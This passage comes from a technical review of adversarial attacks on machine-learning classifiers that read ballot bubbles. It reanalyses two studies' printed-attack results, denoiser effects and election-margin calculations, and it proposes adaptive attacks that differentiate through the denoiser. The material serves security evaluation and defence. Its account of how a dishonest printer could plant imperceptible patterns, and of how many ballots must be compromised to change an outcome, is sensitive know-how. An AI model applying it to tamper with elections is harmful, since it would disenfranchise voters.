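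They also do not say which images, or how many, they used for these figures. Their attacks started from 1,000 blank and filled bubbles that the classifiers had read correctly in digital form. If the clean test had used the same bubbles, accuracy should have been at least as high without an attack as with one. But ResNet-20 read all 1,000 printed bubbles correctly under the weakest attacks, whereas it read 97.6 per cent correctly in the clean test. If it misread 2.4 per cent of such bubbles, and the errors were independent, the probability of reading all 1,000 correctly would be 0.976 to the power 1,000, or about 3 in 100 billion.

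The clean test therefore probably used a different set of images, perhaps one with marginal marks. On the digital validation set that includes marginal marks, the SVM scored 97.84 per cent and CaiT scored 99.61 per cent, close to their 97.7 and 99.4 per cent on denoised scans. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 both scored 99.72 per cent on that digital set, so if the clean test did include marginal marks, their accuracy after denoising was still more than 2 points lower. A separate print run with poorer alignment could also explain the low clean figures.

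### Which gains are larger than chance

A difference of a few images in 1,000 can easily be due to chance. Suppose the denoiser corrects b images that the classifier had misclassified and spoils c images that it had classified correctly. If the denoiser had no real effect on accuracy, each changed image would be equally likely to fall into either group, and b − c would typically be about √(b + c) in size. By the usual convention, McNemar's test treats a difference about twice that size or larger as statistically significant.

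Neither study reports b and c, but the error counts limit them. If the 2026 test also used 1,000 images, then for the SVM b is at most 64, the number of errors before denoising, and c is at most 23, the number after it. Even at these limits, b − c is 41 and √(b + c) is about 9.3, so the gain is 4.4 times the typical chance difference. On the same assumption, the ratio for CaiT is at least 4.1. Both gains are too large to attribute to chance, as are all four gains on printed images in the 2025 study, where the lowest ratio is 7.2.

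VGG-16's net gain of one image and ResNet-20's gain in 2026 are both too small to show an improvement. Even if the U-Net corrected four of ResNet-20's images and spoiled none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. If the test used all 10,652 images in the printed validation set, ResNet-20's gain would be about 43 images and the lowest possible ratio would be 1.8, which is suggestive. VGG-16's gain would be about 11 images, which could still be chance unless the U-Net changed fewer than about 30 of VGG-16's decisions.

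The same method applies to the loss of accuracy on digital images in the 2025 study. ResNet-20's two new errors could be chance. The SVM's 24 additional errors give a ratio of at least 1.96, the value if the SVM misread no image both with and without the denoiser. It almost certainly misread some both times, which would raise the ratio, so its loss of accuracy is probably real.

A classifier that reads all 500 blank bubbles correctly could still produce about 6 false votes per 1,000 blank bubbles. If it misreads a share e of blank bubbles, it will get all 500 right with probability (1 − e)^500, which stays above 5 per cent until e reaches about 0.6 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger than these calculations imply, because bubbles on the same sheet share its alignment and contrast. At 96 bubbles a page, 1,000 bubbles fill only 11 sheets, so one badly scanned sheet could cause many errors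 at once.

### Why the two studies do not compare the two networks

The autoencoder removed 98 per cent of ResNet-20's errors and the U-Net 14 per cent, but the two were tested under very different conditions, so these figures do not show that the autoencoder is better. Without a denoiser, ResNet-20's accuracy on scans was 76.4 per cent in 2025 and 97.2 per cent in 2026, while the SVM's rose from 80.6 to 93.6 per cent.

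Several changes could have caused this. Kamal and colleagues used a different printer, scanner, alignment method and page layout, and trained the classifiers on different images. The 2025 training set was mostly swatches, which are borderline images. A classifier trained on them may have a decision boundary so close to a blank bubble that slight darkening crosses it. The 2026 set replaced the swatches with drawn marks and labelled pen rests as empty, which would train a classifier to ignore small specks. The SVM's accuracy on digital blank and filled bubbles rose from 91.71 to 99.89 per cent between the studies, so the classifiers differed even before printing. No experiment separates the effect of the new training images from that of the new hardware.

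The share of errors a denoiser removes also depends on what caused them. If the 2026 test included marginal marks, some of its errors were on faint crosses that the classifiers misread even in digital form, and no denoiser could be expected to correct those. A fair comparison would train both networks on the same pairs and test them on the same scans with the same classifiers, which neither team did.

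### Marginal marks and unfamiliar machines

In *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots*, Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady describe marginal marks as a common source of dispute in US elections. Kamal and colleagues break down accuracy by type of mark, but only for digital images without a denoiser:

| Mark | Images | SVM | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 5,327 | 99.85 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
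| Filled | 1,810 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Pen rest | 703 | 98.15 | 100.00 | 99.86 |
| Tick | 703 | 94.59 | 99.72 | 99.72 |
| Cross | 703 | 75.68 | 96.02 | 94.45 |
| Scribble, two types | 1,406 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Crosses make up less than 7 per cent of the images but account for 171 of the SVM's 230 errors, 28 of ResNet-20's 30 and 39 of CaiT's 42, so a high overall accuracy can hide a high error rate on crosses. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 99.72 per cent on digital images to 97.6 per cent on denoised scans. If the clean test in the 2026 study covered the full printed validation set, that is about 225 more errors. Spread evenly over all types of mark, they would affect about 2 in every 100 images. If they were all on crosses, ResNet-20 would misclassify about a third of the votes marked with a cross.

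Neither study reports accuracy after denoising for each type of marginal mark, although the printed validation set from the UConn Voter Center could be used to measure it.

Accuracy on images from printers and scanners not used in training is also unknown. The dataset would allow a partial test of this too, because its colour validation images come from a different printer, a Brother HL-L8360CDW. Researchers could convert them to grey and run them through a denoiser trained only on the HP laser prints. Both sets were made with the same scanner, so testing another one would require new scans.

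### Recovering the digital original of a printed code

Research on counterfeiting independently tests how well a network can undo the effects of printing. Some manufacturers print a dense random pattern of black and white cells on their packaging. Each round of printing and scanning loses detail, so a copy should be measurably worse than a genuine print. To defeat this protection, a counterfeiter can train a network on pairs of scans and digital originals, as the ballot teams did, then use it to recover the original pattern from a genuine package and reprint it.

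Taran, Bonev and Voloshynovskiy (2019), in *Clonability of Anti-Counterfeiting Printable Graphical Codes*, tried this with 384 codes on two office laser printers and two inkjets. Each code had 64 by 64 cells, with each cell covering 6 by 6 pixels in the image. They scanned the prints at 1,200 pixels per inch and trained a separate network for each printer on 100 codes, keeping 50 to choose settings and 234 for testing. The network worked on blocks of 24 by 24 pixels and compressed the 576 values in each block to 36 in its middle layer. Since a block holds only 16 cells, 36 numbers are more than enough to record the pattern but too few for the toner noise.

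The table gives the percentage of black-or-white values that each method got wrong. The simple method turns every scanned pixel black or white using a fixed threshold.

| Printer | Simple threshold | Network with narrow middle |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung laser | 11 | 0.21 |
| Lexmark laser | 12 | 0.22 |
| HP inkjet | 13 | 0.69 |
| Canon inkjet | 15 | 0.76 |

The network removed 95 to 98 per cent of the errors. It did slightly better than networks without a narrow middle, which had error rates of 0.22 to 0.98 per cent. Even when average error rates were similar, the errors could be spread differently across codes. About half of the Samsung codes had no errors, whereas almost every Lexmark code had a few.

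Smaller cells are much harder to recover. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) shrank each cell to a single printer dot, about 0.03 millimetres wide, and printed 720 patterns on two industrial presses, the HP Indigo 5500 and 7600. They scanned the prints at 6,400 pixels per inch, or about 8 by 8 pixels per dot, and used a U-Net to recover the originals. When half the dots were black, the U-Net got about 6 to 8 per cent of them wrong, compared with 18 to 20 per cent for thresholding. When only 30 per cent were black, the U-Net's error rate fell to about 1.7 per cent. This may be partly because sparser dots spread into fewer white neighbours.

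Later work shows that copies printed from recovered patterns can make simple checks unreliable. In *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) reprinted patterns that a U-Net had recovered, then compared these copies and genuine prints with the digital original. They measured the probability that a random genuine print would match the original better than a random copy would; guessing would give 50 per cent. With a flatbed scanner, the probability was 74 per cent for one press and 90 per cent for the other. With phone cameras, it ranged from 59 to 97 per cent.

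Comparing a package with an earlier image of the same physical print worked almost perfectly, because every print has accidental dot shapes that a copy does not reproduce. *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) used these shapes to detect copies from small pieces of a pattern. On photographs from an older phone, comparison with the digital original alone was no better than guessing by one measure. Adding an image of the genuine print, taken with a different camera, raised that measure to 99 per cent.

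These experiments test recovery more strictly than the ballot experiments do. Blank bubbles look much alike, so a denoiser can output a clean one without recovering much from the particular scan. A random pattern has no typical shape, so the network has to recover nearly every cell from the scan. The results therefore show that a good scan of a print can preserve much fine detail, and that a network can extract it.

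In other ways, recovering a printed code is easier than recovering a faint pattern from a ballot. The code's cells are fully black or fully white, whereas an imperceptible attack on a ballot under the l-infinity norm changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 grey levels. The researchers also had at least 36 scanned pixels per cell. A ballot scan at 200 dots per inch has only one per original pixel, leaving no extra readings to average out the noise. Near-perfect recovery of printed codes therefore does not imply that a ballot denoiser would restore an attacker's pattern.

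The code experiments also suggest how much a change of printer could matter. Chaban, Taran and colleagues trained a program to recognise genuine patterns from one of two presses, then tested it on genuine patterns from the other. It rejected 99.76 per cent of them when trained on one press and all of them when trained on the other. A counterfeit detector is meant to be sensitive to small differences, so a ballot denoiser might be less affected. But even two units of the same printer model can leave distinguishable traces, according to research that Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) review in *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*. A denoiser may therefore need testing on other printer models and on other units of the model it was trained on.

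## Measuring accuracy on printed adversarial examples

Both ballot teams also printed, scanned and denoised bubbles with an adversarial pattern, then counted how many the classifiers labeled correctly. Some classifiers labeled every attacked bubble correctly, while others mislabeled nearly every attacked blank bubble.

### The two experiments

Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 blank bubbles for each of six classifiers, using only the l-infinity norm. They printed only patterns meant to make the classifier label a blank bubble as marked, because a dishonest printer cannot alter the marks that voters add later. They judged changes of up to 16/255, or 16 grey levels, imperceptible on paper, although they found that the same patterns start to show on a screen.

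Their attack was APGD (Auto Projected Gradient Descent), a gradient attack that adjusts its step size as it runs. With the usual loss, it stalled on some models because the computed probability of the network's answer rounded to exactly 1, which made the gradient zero. Both teams therefore maximised the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one, which still gives a usable gradient. With the usual loss, ResNet-20 appeared to classify 64.7 per cent of unprinted examples correctly at 16/255, but with the new loss it classified none correctly.

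Kamal and colleagues ran six attacks at six budgets on four classifiers, using 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles each time. That makes 144,000 printed examples, enough to fill 1,500 sheets. Three of the attacks were versions of APGD for the l-infinity, l1 and l2 norms. The other three limited the number of changed pixels:

- The l0 attack could change each chosen pixel by any amount.
- The l0 + l-infinity attack could change 20 pixels, each by no more than a set amount.
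- The l0 + σ-map attack favoured places where neighbouring pixels already differ, such as the oval's outline, because changes are harder to see there.

To set the imperceptible budgets, each of the six election-security experts on the panel chose a level for every attack on every classifier, and the team used the most common choice for each attack.

### Accuracy before and after printing

At 16/255, all six classifiers in the 2025 experiment misread every attacked blank bubble in digital form. The table gives the percentage of these bubbles they read correctly after printing, scanning and denoising.

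| Classifier | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 98.4 | 22.6 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Twins | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| CaiT | 100 | 97.4 | 13.6 |

The next table gives the 2026 results at the budgets derived from the experts' answers. Each cell shows the percentage of all 1,000 images classified correctly, first in digital form and then after printing, scanning and denoising.

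| Attack | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 50.0 → 58.3 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 50.0 → 54.0 |
| l1, 20 | 50.0 → 60.3 | 50.0 → 70.8 | 0.0 → 97.1 | 49.9 → 50.1 |
| l2, 2 | 50.0 → 55.2 | 0.0 → 94.6 | 0.0 → 98.9 | 49.8 → 50.3 |
| l0, 1 pixel | 100.0 → 100.0 | 88.9 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| l0 + l-infinity, 20 pixels, 64/255 | 100.0 → 96.0 | 53.7 → 100.0 | 50.0 → 100.0 | 99.7 → 91.9 |
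| l0 + σ-map, 1 pixel | 100.0 → 100.0 | 50.0 → 99.9 | 55.8 → 97.5 | 93.0 → 96.3 |

The l-infinity attack completely defeated VGG-16 and ResNet-20 in digital form but had no effect on them after printing and denoising. The l1 attack still cut VGG-16's accuracy to 70.8 per cent, so a test using only the l-infinity norm would have missed this weakness. Model size did not predict robustness. The largest network, CaiT, stayed near 50 per cent accuracy under l1 and l2, while the smallest model, the SVM, fell to 55.2 per cent under l2.

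Some of the errors probably have little to do with the attack. In 2025, Twins misclassified about 79 of the 500 bubbles whether the budget was 4/255 or 16/255, although it had classified every clean print correctly. CaiT's results for the 20-pixel attack are similar. Its accuracy on the prints was only 90.7 per cent even when no pixel had changed by more than 4 grey levels, which caused no errors in digital form. If the perturbations had caused these errors, larger budgets should have caused clearly more. A fault in one print run would explain the results more easily, but neither team reports the classifiers' accuracy on unattacked bubbles from the same sheets.

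All these classifiers were trained on borderline marks as well as on blank and filled bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues found that printed attacks did not work on versions trained only on blank and filled bubbles. But those versions were under 80 per cent accurate on validation images that included swatches, so they could not replace the others. The teams' results suggest a trade-off between reading borderline marks and resisting attacks. A classifier that must count a faint tick as a vote usually needs a decision boundary closer to the blank bubble, so an attacker can cross it with a smaller change to the image.

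### What a score of 50 per cent means

In the 2026 results, an accuracy of 50 per cent can mean that the classifier read all 500 filled bubbles correctly and misread all 500 blank ones, rather than guessing. Kamal and colleagues report that this split is common. A filled bubble contains so much ink that a faint change rarely makes it look blank.

Let r be the accuracy on all 1,000 images, written as a fraction, and r_blank the accuracy on the blank ones. If the classifier reads every filled bubble correctly, then:

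r = (1 + r_blank) / 2, so r_blank = 2r − 1

For VGG-16 under the l1 attack, r is 0.708 and r_blank is 0.416, so the model misclassified about 58 per cent of the blank bubbles. The formula fails when r is below 0.5, because the classifier must then have misclassified some filled bubbles too. This applies to VGG-16 and ResNet-20, whose digital scores are zero. Part of their rise from 0 to 100 per cent therefore comes from classifying altered filled bubbles correctly, but a ballot printer cannot alter filled bubbles.

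For scores above 0.5, the formula gives the highest possible share of blank bubbles that were misread. If half of VGG-16's 292 errors under l1 were on filled bubbles, it would have misread 29 per cent of the blank ones rather than 58 per cent. The printed results under stronger l1 attacks support the formula, since VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT all level off at exactly 50 per cent.

The conversion makes it possible to compare the two years under the same l-infinity budget of 16/255:

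| Classifier | Blank bubbles read correctly, 2025 | Blank bubbles read correctly, 2026 (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0% | 17% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 96% | 100% |
| CaiT | 14% | 8% |

The teams used different printers, training images and denoisers, but the same two classifiers failed. This suggests the outcome depends more on the classifier than on which of the two denoisers is used.

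CaiT's design may explain this. The classifier divides the image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and the l-infinity and l2 attacks on it produced square patterns in the printed examples. Coarse patterns survive blurring better than changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. They are also easier to see, and the experts were stricter about CaiT. None accepted more than 8/255 under l-infinity or more than 4 under l1. The team still applied the pooled values of 16/255 and 20 to CaiT.

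The experts' average choice for l1 was 12.25, well below the 20 that Kamal and colleagues used, although they defend the pooled values by saying that the experts' average choices were higher. For each classifier, the following table instead uses the largest tested budget that at least four of the six experts accepted. The percentages are the shares of blank bubbles misread, calculated with the formula above.

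| Classifier | l-infinity | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 83% at 16/255 | 79% at 20 | 100% at 3 |
| VGG-16 | 0% at 16/255 | 11% at 8 | 11% at 2 |
| ResNet-20 | 0% at 16/255 | 6% at 20 | 2% at 2 |
| CaiT | 0.2% at 4/255 | 51% at 4 | 99% at 2 |

With these stricter budgets, CaiT no longer looks weak under l-infinity, and VGG-16 looks much better under l1. CaiT still fails under l2, misreading about 37 per cent of the blank bubbles even at a budget of 1, which all six experts accepted.

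### How much stronger a printed attack must be

The results at different budgets show that printing and denoising usually weaken an attack without making it impossible. The table gives the smallest tested budget at which each classifier misread at least a quarter of the 1,000 images, first in digital form and then after printing and denoising.

| Classifier | l-infinity (out of 255) | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
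| SVM | 4 → 16 | 4 → 20 | 1 → 2 |
| VGG-16 | 8 → 64 | 2 → 20 | 2 → 3 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 → 64 | 2 → 200 | 1 → 5 |
| CaiT | 8 → 16 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 2 |

These steps are coarse because the team tested only six budgets per attack. Still, ResNet-20 is protected because an attacker needs a much larger budget, one that the experts would notice. For CaiT, the required budget at most doubles.

The printer's limited range of shades may explain why l-infinity attacks lose so much of their effectiveness. A limit of 16 grey levels per pixel is only about two steps on a printer that can produce 37 shades, and blurring then averages changes that lighten one pixel and darken its neighbour. An l1 budget of 20 can instead darken 100 pixels by 51 levels each. The printer can reproduce these specks as extra dots, some of which are likely to survive.

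### Did printing or the denoiser stop the attacks?

Neither study shows how much of the protection came from the denoiser. Both teams passed every printed adversarial example through it before classification, and neither reports what happened without it. When VGG-16 goes from 0 to 100 per cent, printing may have destroyed the pattern, the denoiser may have removed it, or each may have done part of the work. (The attacks also took no account of the denoiser, so these scores do not show how it would fare against an attacker who did.)

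Printing alone can stop many attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this with colour photographs and Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the images. They then ran the classifier on the results without denoising them.

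They measured the effect with a destruction rate:

d = (attacks that worked digitally but failed after printing) / (attacks that worked digitally)

Both counts include only images that the classifier classifies correctly in their clean digital form. The rate ranges from 0, when every successful attack still causes a misclassification, to 1, when none does.

The team compared three attacks. The "fast" method moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method raises the loss in many small steps. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. For each attack and budget, they tested 102 random images and 102 images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80 per cent confidence.

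| Attack | Budget (out of 255) | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, confident successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Fast | 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 90.3% | 91.9% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer adjustments, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Iterative attacks were less likely to survive when the test used only the images that had fooled the classifier most confidently before printing. In separate tests on digital images, changing brightness and contrast destroyed under 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative attacks at a budget of 16. Blur, noise or file compression could destroy 80 to 90 per cent of the iterative attacks.

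The destruction rate can also be calculated for the 2025 ballot results. Because every attack at 16/255 worked digitally, the rate for printing and denoising together equals the printed accuracy. It was 0 per cent for the SVM, 14 per cent for CaiT, 84 per cent for Twins, 96 per cent for ResNet-20 and 100 per cent for the other two. Printing and photographing alone produced rates from 5 to 93 per cent across the budgets that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Since APGD is also iterative, printing could plausibly account for most of the protection in the ballot studies, but the images, classifiers and cameras differ too much to estimate its share.

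More recently, Purnekar and colleagues attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a page. Two standard iterative attacks succeeded on all the image patches in digital form, but on only 27.2 and 22.8 per cent after printing and scanning, again with no denoiser. Part of this drop is specific to the task, because the attack hides the traces that identify the printer, and reprinting the image on the same machine adds new ones.

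### An experiment that would separate the two

The table shows which combinations the ballot teams measured. "Attacked" means bubbles with an adversarial pattern.

| Images | Digital, no denoiser | Digital, with denoiser | Printed, no denoiser | Printed, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacked, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Clean, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
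| Attacked, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the teams still have their files, they could fill the two gaps for attacked images without printing anything new. They could run the existing scans through the classifier without the denoiser, and run the digital adversarial images through the denoiser.

Accuracy on attacked scans without a denoiser would still be hard to interpret alone, because printing also darkens clean bubbles enough to cause errors. The experiment therefore needs clean and attacked copies of the same bubbles on the same sheets. Suppose that, without the denoiser, VGG-16 misread 29 per cent of the clean blank bubbles and 30 per cent of the attacked ones. Printing would have destroyed nearly all of the attack, and the denoiser would only be correcting the darker tones. If the error rate on attacked bubbles were instead 95 per cent, the attack would have survived printing, and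 most of the defence would come from the denoiser.

The comparison could show that the denoiser makes CaiT less accurate. If CaiT misclassified 60 per cent of the attacked blank bubbles without the denoiser and 99 per cent with it, the denoiser would be restoring an adversarial pattern that printing had weakened.

To test whether the exact pattern of the attacker's pixel changes matters, the researchers could print a third copy of each bubble with those changes shuffled to random positions. The shuffled changes have the same size under all four norms and darken the bubble by the same total amount, but they no longer follow the classifier's gradient. If they caused as many errors as the original changes, the classifier would be reacting to extra ink in general. Five hundred bubbles in three versions make 1,500 images, which fit on 16 sheets.

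The researchers should also print some patterns many times, because a single print of each cannot show whether the same patterns succeed repeatedly. As Mahmood and colleagues point out, a ballot printer needs only one pattern that works, and can put it on every ballot. ResNet-20's error rate of about 6 per cent under l1 could mean that every pattern fools the classifier on about 6 prints in 100, because of random printing noise. It could also mean that about 6 patterns in 100 fool it on nearly every print. An attacker who found one of those patterns by test printing would then succeed almost every time.

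### Why similarity did not predict success

One might expect the best printed attacks to be those whose patterns come through the printer most accurately. Kamal and colleagues tested this by comparing each digital pattern with its printed version. They used three measures:

- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical difference between corresponding pixels.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical images.
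- Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) compares the overall distributions of values, with 0 for identical distributions.

The last column of the table is the average accuracy of the four classifiers on the printed and denoised images, so a lower number means a more effective attack.

| Attack | RMSE | SSIM | KL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.062 | 0.442 | 5.71 | 78% |
| l1 | 0.069 | 0.415 | 12.18 | 70% |
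| l2 | 0.058 | 0.474 | 0.52 | 75% |
| l0 | 0.054 | 0.481 | 22.70 | 100% |
| l0 + l-infinity | 0.078 | 0.250 | 22.49 | 97% |
| l0 + σ-map | 0.068 | 0.455 | 22.71 | 98% |

The l0 attack had the lowest RMSE and the highest SSIM, but it caused no errors. The l1 attack was the most effective on average but had the second-worst RMSE and SSIM.

The RMSE figures mostly measure printing noise. An l2 budget of 2 over 2,000 pixels limits the adversarial pattern to a root mean square change of at most 2/√2,000, or about 0.045, which is smaller than the measured error of 0.058. If the pattern had vanished and nothing else had changed, the RMSE would have been 0.045 or less, which would have counted as a better match than the one measured.

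The linear classifier with 2,000 weights of equal size w shows why noise can make the match worse without stopping the attack. Without printing, an attacker who changes each pixel by ε moves the classifier's total by 2,000εw. Suppose printing keeps half of the pattern and adds independent noise of typical size ε to each pixel. The remaining half of the pattern moves the total by 1,000εw, while the noise mostly cancels and moves it by only about 45εw. The RMSE is √(0.5² + 1²) × ε, or about 1.12ε. If printing had instead erased the pattern without adding noise, the RMSE would be lower, at ε, but the attack would have no effect.

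Similarity averaged over all four classifiers also cannot explain why their accuracies differ. The same l1 figures apply to CaiT, at 50.1 per cent accuracy, and ResNet-20, at 97.1 per cent. It would be more useful to measure how far the printed pattern moves each classifier's score towards the wrong class.

### How much error an election can tolerate

Mahmood and colleagues note that a leading defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, had a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent. Researchers consider this a success, but elections require a much lower error rate.

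Their example of a race with a two-point margin gives the leader 41.5 per cent of the ballots and leaves 12 per cent blank. As before, 30 per cent of the leader's voters whose ballots seem to have two marks submit them anyway. If q is the share of ballots that carry an adversarial bubble which the classifier misreads, the margin moves by:

shift = q × (0.12 + 0.3 × 0.415) ≈ 0.245q

The first term counts blank ballots that become votes for the rival, and the second counts votes that the leader loses. If every ballot has an adversarial bubble and robust accuracy is 90 per cent, q is 0.1 and the margin moves by about 2.5 points. A 2-point lead disappears when q reaches about 0.082. ResNet-20 misread at most 5.8 per cent of blank bubbles under the most effective attack at the pooled budgets, which limits the shift to about 1.4 points. That could reverse a 1-point lead but not a 2-point lead.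 For CaiT under l2, the limit is about 24 points.

An attacker would have reason to stay below such a limit, because many voters would see a warning about double votes and officials might investigate. With a weak classifier, the attacker can tamper with fewer ballots. Kamal and colleagues derive the share p that the attacker must compromise to win with a chosen probability:

p × (1 + Δ − p_b) = Δ + z√(V/N)

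Here Δ is the leader's margin, p_b is the leader's share and N is the number of ballots. V is the variance of one ballot's effect on the margin, and z is 1.645 for a 95 per cent chance of success. The formula assumes that the classifier misreads every adversarial bubble and that officials discard the vote whenever a ballot seems to have two marks in the race.

Nevada state legislative contests in 2020 averaged about 34,000 ballots. If the leader in a race of that size has 45 per cent, the rival has 43 per cent and 12 per cent are blank, the attacker must compromise about 5 per cent of the ballots, or roughly 1,700. If the classifier misreads only some adversarial bubbles, the required share is 5 per cent divided by the misread rate. This share stays at about 5 per cent for CaiT under l2 but rises to about 86 per cent for ResNet-20 under l1.

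## Testing attacks that take the denoiser and the printer into account

Both ballot teams computed their attacks against the classifier alone, although it received only denoised scans. Mahmood and colleagues state that they used only the classifier's weights, and suggest that future attacks could also use the denoiser's. Kamal and colleagues' attack formula also contains only the classifier's parameters.

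An attacker who accounts for the printer and the denoiser should do at least as well as one who ignores them, because the first attacker can still use the simpler attack. The published figures are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy against such an attacker, apart from random variation between prints.

### Why the denoiser is unlikely to stay secret

An attack on the classifier alone would be a realistic test if the attacker could not learn how the denoiser works, but in US elections the attacker probably could. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the latest federal standard for voting equipment, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0, requires manufacturers to publish how their machines classify a bubble (requirement 1.1.6-G). Kamal and colleagues quote another line: "Manufacturers must not make their specifications proprietary." These rules would presumably also cover a denoiser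 that cleans each bubble before classification, since it is part of how the machine reads a mark.

A published description can omit the trained weights, and neither team quotes a rule that explicitly requires them. But an attacker who knows the design could train a similar denoiser, and Purnekar and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations often transfer between models with different architectures. Election equipment also stays in service for a long time, so an attacker has more time to obtain the details.

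When Mahmood and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no manufacturer with a system certified to VVSG 2.0. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which runs the certification programme, has since certified at least three. Its January list, *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), includes Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, certified on 7 July 2025, and Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1, certified on 26 November 2025. Verity Vanguard 1.1, a paper-based system with tabulators for polling places and central counting, followed on 26 June 2026 (EAC, 2026).

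ES&S, Liberty Vote, Unisyn and VotingWorks also have systems in testing, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test*. The change will be gradual, since states choose whether to take part in the federal programme and older machines remain in use. ES&S's *VVSG FAQ* says the company's systems now in use are certified to VVSG 1.0. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* says five counties and one city in Virginia planned to use Vanguard for the first time in November 2026. A VVSG 2.0 certificate does not imply that a machine uses a neural network to read marks.

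### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

A denoiser g followed by a classifier f is simply a longer network, f(g(x)). Both parts consist of operations that training software can differentiate, so an evaluator can compute how each pixel of the original input affects the final answer. The chain rule gives the gradient:

∇ₓ L( f(g(x)), y ) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L( f(u), y ), where u = g(x)

The second factor is the classifier's gradient at the denoised image u. J(x) is the Jacobian of the denoiser, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Multiplying by its transpose carries the gradient back through the denoiser. An attack on the classifier alone omits J and computes the gradient at x, an image the classifier never receives. Including the denoiser adds little computation because the 2025 autoencoder is a very small network.

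An example with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Let each pixel's value be its darkness, from 0 for white to 1 for black, and let both pixels start as light grey. The denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of the two:

g(x₁, x₂) = ( (x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2 )

The classifier computes the score 3u₁ − u₂ and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the unattacked image scores 0.1 below that threshold, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The table shows the effect of two perturbations.

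| Perturbation | After the denoiser | Rise in score without denoiser | Rise in score with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the first pixel, lighten the second: (ε, −ε) | (0, 0) | 4ε | 0 |
| Darken both: (ε, ε) | (ε, ε) | 2ε | 2ε |

An attacker who knows only the classifier follows the signs of its weights, 3 and −1, and chooses the first perturbation. The denoiser removes it completely, so the system appears robust at every budget. The chain rule gives different weights for the whole system:

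Jᵀw = ( (3 − 1)/2, (3 − 1)/2 ) = (1, 1)

Both weights are positive, so the adaptive attacker darkens both pixels. The score crosses the threshold once ε exceeds 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Without the denoiser, the first perturbation would have succeeded once ε exceeded 0.025. The denoiser therefore provides some protection in this example by doubling the perturbation size an attacker needs. The test on the classifier alone would have made that protection look unlimited.

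If the classifier's weights were 1 and −1, the combined weights would both be zero and no attack could succeed, but the system would also produce the same output for every image and could not read marks. A useful ballot denoiser has to preserve some faint patterns, because a light tick may be a vote. An adaptive attack searches the patterns the denoiser preserves for one that the classifier misclassifies.

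Mahmood and colleagues had already applied this principle to image resizing. The Twins transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software must first enlarge each 40-by-50-pixel bubble. When the team computed perturbations at the larger size, shrinking the images for printing and enlarging them again removed most of the adversarial signal. They therefore included the enlargement in the model under attack and computed the perturbation directly for the small image. Under that attack, Twins classified only 1.1 per cent of the digital bubbles correctly at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They could have included the denoiser in the same way.

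An evaluator could first attack the denoiser and classifier together, f(g(x)), on digital images and compare the result with an attack on the classifier f alone. This would measure how much the denoiser contributes to the defense before printing adds its own effects.

### Averaging over a random print-and-scan chain

Printing and scanning are harder to include in an attack because they have no formula that software can differentiate, and they produce a slightly different image each time. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for handling such random distortions, called expectation over transformation, which optimizes a perturbation to work well on average over many possible distortions.

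With the denoiser included, and with the attack aimed at any wrong answer, the problem becomes:

maximise E over t from T of [ L( f(g(t(x + δ))), y ) ] subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

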